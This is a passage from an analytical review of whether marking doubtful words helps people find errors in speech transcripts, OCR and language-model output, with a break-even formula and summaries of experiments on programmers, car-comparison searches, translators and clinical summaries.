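with marks: k × (m + g) + (1 − k) × (u − l)

Subtracting one from the other removes m and u:

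change = k × g − (1 − k) × l

So marks help people find more errors overall only when

k > l / (g + l)

In 2008, g and l were both 11 points, which puts the break-even coverage at 50%. (The thesis gives a slightly lower baseline for marked errors, which would make g 12 points and the break-even 48%.)

At their best thresholds, the nine 2025 recognisers had coverage of 36% to 64%. The rule predicts a change of 0.36 × 11 − 0.64 × 11, or about −3 points, at 36% coverage and about +3 points at 64%. In a transcript with 60 errors, people would find about two fewer errors with the worst marks and about two more with the best. Five of the recognisers are above the break-even point, two are on it and two are below.

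If dropped words count as unmarked errors, coverage falls to roughly 30–52% and the predicted change falls to between −4.4 and +0.4 points. Only Rev AI's coverage would still be above 50%.

Marking more words raises coverage but adds false alarms, and g shrinks if people respond by ignoring the marks. Participants in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment disliked the heavy marks, which suggests this could happen, but the experiment didn't measure g.

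The rule also doesn't account for time. In the 2008 study, marks added 0.7 seconds per paragraph, and a gain of 3 points amounted to one extra error found in about 20 paragraphs. Taken at face value, each extra error took about 14 seconds to find. That is worth the time for a medical report, but probably not for a casual email.

Someone who reads only the marked words misses every unmarked error, so l equals the full rate at which they would otherwise have found those errors. With the 2008 figures, l is 82 points and the break-even coverage is 82/93, or 88%. Below that coverage, people would find fewer errors than if they read everything without marks, though they might still save enough time to make marking worthwhile.

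Such high coverage is possible, but people have to check a lot of text to get it. The stretches that Sperber and colleagues selected contained 53% of the words and had a WER of 21.2%, against 2.5% for the rest, so they held about 90% of the errors.

### What if the loss on unmarked errors is smaller?

The least certain number in the rule is l, because the 2008 result for unmarked errors was not statistically significant. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 24 points. The table keeps g at 11 points and varies l.

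| Loss on unmarked errors (l) | Break-even coverage | Change at 36% coverage | Change at 64% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | +4 points | +7 points |
| 5 points | 31% | +1 point | +5 points |
| 11 points | 50% | −3 points | +3 points |
| 24 points | 69% | −11 points | −2 points |

Any marks that people notice will help if there is no loss, but even the best marks of 2025 do slight harm if the loss is 24 points. The evidence doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, so 50% is a best guess, not a design standard.

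The rule also assumes that g and l stay the same when coverage changes, which the letter-search experiment by Moher and colleagues contradicts. Red circles that were right 75% of the time raised detection of circled letters by 26 points and lowered detection of the others by 21. With those figures, the rule predicts that circles right only 25% of the time would lower overall detection by 9 points, but detection rose by 4 because people who saw unreliable circles kept searching outside them.

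By the same logic, the predicted loss of 3 points at 36% coverage may be too large. The 2008 figures come from a display with about 62% coverage, and people might trust a display with lower coverage less. But correctors may not notice the lower coverage, because they see the false alarms but never learn about the unmarked errors they miss. The 2008 and 2025 marks had similar precision, so people who judged by the false alarms would trust both about equally.

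It is also unsafe to apply the 2008 figures to other tasks. Without marks, people found 81% of the errors in text they had just dictated, but removed only 47% in live editing. Sperber and colleagues' transcribers lowered the WER by only about a quarter. Marks can help more when people miss that many errors, but only if people can work out the right word once they look.

The live-editing experiment is too imprecise to test the rule. Balanced marks appeared on about 4% of the words, and about 6% of the words were wrong. If half the marks were on errors, they covered about a third of the errors, and the rule predicts a loss of about 4 points. The experiment found a gain of 1 point, with a plausible range of −7 to +9, which includes the predicted loss, no effect and a useful benefit.

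### Why marks didn't make people faster

The best explanation is that people spend most of their time reading or listening, and marks don't shorten that unless people skip words. At a quarter of a second per word, reading took about 5 of the 9 seconds that Vertanen and Kristensson's participants spent on a plain paragraph. Sperber and colleagues estimated that each word took 1.8 seconds in the plain editing display before any typing, and that typing a word added 3.9 seconds. Since 18% of the words needed a change, about 70% of the time went on something other than typing or struggling with difficult words.

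Correct words take up a larger share of editing time as recognisers improve. At the speeds of Valor Miró and colleagues' lecturers during full editing, that share is 56% when the WER is 20% and 86% when it is 5%. The lecturers saved a lot of time only when they stopped checking the unmarked words, and part of that saving came from leaving errors unfixed.

In Suhm's experiment, the time people spent fixing errors probably hid any gain from highlighting, which could shorten only a small part of each correction. But fixing time can't be the whole explanation, because people were slightly slower with marks even when Vertanen and Kristensson replaced fixing with a single click and when Nowrin and Vertanen timed only listening and answering.

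False alarms may account for some of that slowdown. Paragraphs in the 2008 experiment averaged about 1.4 of them, so half a second spent on each would explain the extra 0.7 seconds. Half a second is about as long as it takes to read two words, which is plausible for a quick second look.

The time that marking adds is easier to calculate when people check a transcript by listening, because a slowed phrase takes longer to play whether it is right or wrong. Slowing a phrase added about 0.9 seconds of playback. Slowing only the doubtful phrases added an average of 0.45 seconds per phrase, so the voice must have slowed about half of all phrases. If the error rates from the pilot held, about a quarter of the slowed phrases were false alarms, which added 0.12 seconds per phrase, or less than 3% of the total time. People didn't hesitate longer afterwards either, answering 1.86 seconds after playback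 ended, compared with 1.98 seconds at normal speed.

In the Tokyo trial, perfect highlighting reduced correction time by 2% on average. The reduction should have been much larger if false alarms were the main obstacle, but a trial with only five participants is weak evidence.

Small samples explain why the results disagree, and could also have kept the studies from detecting a modest gain. Sperber and colleagues had more data than most, with 3,304 corrected stretches across four displays, and estimated that the colours added 0.1 seconds per word. But the software had already chosen stretches made up mostly of doubtful words, so the colours gave little extra information. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about marks in an ordinary transcript, where most words are right.

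An experiment using Vertanen and Kristensson's task would need roughly 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving in time, judging by the variation between their participants. It would need about 150 to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point rise in the overall detection rate. The largest experiment in the table had 48. Giving each person more paragraphs would reduce the number of people needed, since some of the variation comes from the paragraphs.

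## What the results predict for checking language-model output

The speech and OCR experiments suggest five predictions about people who check text written by a language model. The table lists each one with a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Marks save little time if people still have to read everything | Total time falls by more than about 10%, with no more errors left |
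| People find more of the marked errors | People find the same errors just as often without marks |
| People find fewer of the unmarked errors | People find the same unmarked errors just as often when other words have marks |
| People ignore heavy marking | Marked errors stand out as much when the display marks a fifth of the words as when it marks 4% |
| People like marks that don't help them | People rate useless marks below useful ones, or below plain text |

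The limit of 10% comes from Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment. The prediction about marked errors is the best supported. The one about people's opinions is the least supported, because the people who corrected speech transcripts were divided about the marks.

### How generated text differs from a transcript

People correcting speech-recognition or OCR transcripts can check the recording or the page. A summary or translation also has a source, but a model's answer to a question may have none, so the reader has to look for evidence. If an answer makes 20 factual claims, 2 of them false, and each takes a minute to look up, checking everything takes 20 minutes. If the display marks 4 claims, 1 of them false, checking only those takes 4 minutes but misses the other false claim. This is worthwhile if the missed claim does less harm than losing 16 minutes. The corresponding limit for lecture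 transcripts with 60% coverage was 25 seconds per error. When each check is slow, even mediocre marks can save a lot of time, although 3 of the 4 minutes in this example are spent checking true claims.

Readers without a source also find few errors on their own. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 90 people compare cars using either an ordinary search engine or a tool that answered questions with GPT-3.5. On a comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 93% of the search-engine users chose the right car, but only 47% of the GPT-3.5 users did. Nobody who received a wrong measurement asked about it again. Marking is therefore more useful when readers have no source, provided they can look the claim up somewhere. Readers who can't are no better off than caption readers, who learn only that a word is doubtful.

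A low probability, on the other hand, means less in generated text than in a transcript. A speaker said one particular word, so if a recogniser can't decide between "quickly" and "soon", at least one of them is wrong. A model writing its own sentence can use either. Take an invented sentence about a library that really opened in 1963:

> The library opened in 1936 and quickly became popular with students.

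| Word | Probability | Likely alternatives | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 0.92 | 1963 | Yes |
| quickly | 0.40 | soon, later | No |
| popular | 0.45 | a favourite, well known | No |

With a threshold of 0.5, the display would mark "quickly" and "popular" but leave the wrong date unmarked. Marks based on token probabilities are therefore less useful in language-model output than in a transcript. They should work better on names, dates and measurements, where usually only one value can be right, than on the surrounding wording.

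One way around the problem is to have the model answer several times and mark the claims that change between answers. This would ignore a switch between "quickly" and "soon". But if every answer gives 1936, the date will look certain even if it is wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026) identifies this as a blind spot of such methods, because they show the least uncertainty when a model keeps repeating the same false claim.

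A false claim can also fill a sentence, whereas a recogniser's mistake usually affects a word or two. If a model names the wrong architect for the library, it may go on to list that architect's other buildings with high confidence, because they fit the name. Any doubt would show only at the name, which makes word-by-word marks less useful.

Marks on whole claims may do better, since a mark anywhere in a long claim can be enough to make the reader check it. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports on a detector that prompts a language model to find false passages. Its marks overlapped 7,542 of 10,066 such passages (74.9%), higher coverage than any of the nine speech recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the misses as mistakes by the human labellers. If that is right, coverage was nearer 89%, but this figure relies on one model's classification. The measure is also lenient,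 because any overlap counts as a hit. Marks that were too long included 23 extra words on average, and marks that were too short missed 31. The extra words take about 6 seconds to read. A mark that stops too soon is worse, because the reader may check the marked part and accept the rest.

Omissions are the most serious limitation, because they leave nothing to mark. A speech recogniser can at least score the gap between two words. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial products that write clinical notes from consultations, and found that omissions made up 23.1% of the errors. In other published audits the share was between 54% and 86%. A display that marked every false statement would therefore cover between 14% and 77% of the errors, depending on the audit. If omissions are more than half of the errors, coverage can't reach 50%, the rough break-even point for people who read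 everything.

These shares are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as an error, which is rarely a problem with transcripts. In the same audit, changing only the instructions to the AI reviewers raised the proportion of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Software that looks for errors has trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Coverage of 93% is above the 88% estimated earlier, so it would be enough even for someone who reads only the marked passages. But Litvak did not count false alarms, so we can't tell from the paper how much correct text that reader would also have to check.

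### Code, car comparisons and translations

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer saw one solution in plain text, one that highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one that highlighted tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered about the same number of characters in total.

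| Display | Average time (limit 10 min) | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens changed | Same tokens changed in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 9.3 min | 38% | | |
| Low probability | 9.6 min | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Predicted edits | 8.6 min | 50% | 65% | 47% |

The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code, such as "if" and "return", and hardly affected what people changed. The highlights based on predicted edits did affect what people changed, and people finished 7% faster with them than with plain text, though the difference could be chance (p = .066). The differences in tests passed weren't significant either. The predicted-edit highlights were close to a best case, since they were based on edits by people who had already corrected the same solutions. Codex also made blunders that current models rarely make, such as using syntax that doesn't exist in Python,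 so the errors left for people to find are probably subtler now.

Token probabilities did help in a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, who used them only to mark measurements. They had 120 people make three car comparisons with a tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers, another saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third saw those in red and the rest in green. The researchers set up the last comparison so that the first answer would often contain a wrong measurement with a low probability. The right car was chosen by 26% of people with plain answers, 53% with red marks, and 58% with red and green. Both gains were statistically significant and much larger than the 11 points in Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment.

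The marks worked by making people ask again, which took extra time. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with marks asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. However, the setup made the marks likely to fall on the error. If the wrong measurement had come with a high probability, people might have done no better than with plain answers, and they might have done worse if it had been marked green.

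In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 professional translators, who had a source text and had to correct the whole translation. Each edited Italian or Dutch machine translations of about 8,700 English words from medical abstracts and social media posts. For each language, three translators worked without highlights, and three worked with each of three kinds of highlights. The first kind was based on the translation model's own uncertainty, and the second came from a separate error detector. The third marked passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed, which is about as good as highlighting can get.

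None of the three made people consistently faster. On medical texts, about two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights than in a later session without them, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, the same share were faster with highlights, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators may stop to check highlighted medical terms, while problems of style are quick to fix. They also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed meanings and altered numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without.

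The prediction about time has held so far, since none of these experiments has shown a reliable saving of more than 10% for people who went through the whole text. The programmers may be an exception. The ten-minute limit stopped 70% of them before they finished with plain text but only 44% with predicted edits, so the saving might have been larger without the limit.

As predicted, people also found more of the marked errors, at least when the marks fell on real mistakes. The search experiment shows this most clearly. The results for programmers and translators are consistent with this, although changing a highlighted token doesn't always correct an error.

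### Did people miss more of the unmarked errors?

At first sight, the programmers seem to have neglected the code that wasn't highlighted. When the display highlighted predicted edits, they left 87.1% of the other tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in plain text. But the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have covered. The published averages imply that the highlights covered about 23% of the tokens. If the share s of the other tokens that people left unchanged in plain text is the unknown, then

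79.3 = 0.23 × 53.5 + 0.77 × s

which gives s = 87%. People therefore changed the unhighlighted code about as often with highlights as without. This is only mild evidence against the prediction, because most of those tokens were correct, and a few extra missed errors would hardly alter the average.

One of the three solutions also failed to handle a necessary case, which the tests didn't check. Three of the nine people who saw predicted edits submitted code with only this fault left, as did two of the eleven who saw plain text. These numbers are far too small to compare. In interviews, though, several programmers said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct.

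The translation study makes a similar comparison, which also counts edits rather than errors found. The next table uses the highlights based on other professionals' changes. The percentages for text outside the highlights were calculated from ratios that Sarti and colleagues published.

| Language | Share of highlighted text edited | Same text, no highlights shown | Share of other text edited | Same text, no highlights shown |
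|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Italian | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

The Dutch translators who saw highlights edited far less outside them than those who didn't, as the prediction would suggest, but no more inside them. The Italians who saw highlights edited more everywhere. Sarti and colleagues think that cultural differences may play a part. A simpler explanation is chance, since only three translators in each language worked without highlights. Those three edited 5% of the text in Italian and 14% in Dutch, while the groups with highlights were more alike, at 12% to 16% in Italian and 9% to 11% in Dutch. If the three Italians happened to be light editors and the three Dutch translators heavy ones, the table would look much the same even if highlights had no effect.

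Of the 2026 studies, *CARE* comes closest to a direct test, and it also offers a way to mark omissions. Its software compares a medical summary written by a language model with the source and flags source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without the flags, highlighting any important sentence that was missing. With the flags, the share of true omissions found rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and a review took just over 11 minutes either way. But an omission counted as found if the software flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The clinicians highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences.

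The clinicians also found 22.3% beyond the flags. If that is a share of all true omissions, the flags covered 56.7% and the clinicians found about half of the rest, which is close to the share they found without flags. If it is a share of only the unflagged omissions, they found less than a quarter of them, which would suggest that the flags made them much worse at finding what the software missed. The first interpretation seems more likely, because all three clinicians highlighted more true omissions themselves when they had the flags. Even so, the omissions that the software missed may have been easier or harder to notice than average, and three people are too few to generalise from.

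Two other experiments from 2026 give some reason to worry. In one, *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, the researchers reversed the labels behind the highlights in 10 of 20 texts. They found preliminary evidence that people learned less from those texts, as measured by a quiz. But everyone saw the reversed labels last and on a separate set of texts. Reversing a label can also mark correct text as a likely error, so the experiment can't show how much harm came from leaving errors unmarked.

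In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with the help of a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw the less probable words shaded red agreed with the model more often than people who saw plain text, but their own answers weren't reliably more accurate. One possible explanation is that they treated the unshaded words as checked, a danger that *SpanUQ* also raises. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not separate shaded errors from unshaded ones.

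The prediction about unmarked errors has therefore not been tested on generated text. A proper test would plant the same errors for everyone, showing each error to some people in plain text and to others in text where only other words are marked. If people vary as much as Vertanen and Kristensson's participants did, and each person sees about 13 of the errors in marked text and 13 in plain text, then about 40 people, fewer than took part in several of these experiments, would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 11 points.

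### Heavy marking and people's opinions of the marks

None of these experiments varied the number of marks and counted the errors people found, so the prediction about heavy marking is also untested. One programmer called the low-probability highlights "noise, so I completely ignored it". These highlights were spread over all three solutions, whereas most of the predicted edits were in one, so the programmer could have been complaining about the number of highlights or about how often they were wrong.

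The highlights shown to translators covered between 12% and 20% of the text, about as much as the heavy marks in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment. Translators were still at least twice as likely to edit highlighted text as the rest. They also spent longer on passages with more highlighting, which suggests that they didn't ignore it, although those passages may have contained more errors. But several found the highlights distracting, and some said they disregarded them and checked every sentence.

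The prediction that people like useless marks was mostly wrong. The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study rated the low-probability highlights 2.9 out of 7 for usefulness and the predicted edits 3.9, so they could tell which were better. In the car comparisons, marks doubled the share of people who chose correctly, but people rated their experience slightly lower with marks (3.7 and 3.9 out of 5) than without (4.2), a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the translators said highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although those who had highlights corrected more of the planted errors.

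The best support for the prediction comes from *Highlight All the Phrases*, a 2025 paper on two experiments with 208 people in total. Participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase of an answer by how factual it was likely to be, and said it made the answer easier to check than plain text did. But the experiments measured only people's ratings, so they don't show whether the colours helped anyone find a false claim.
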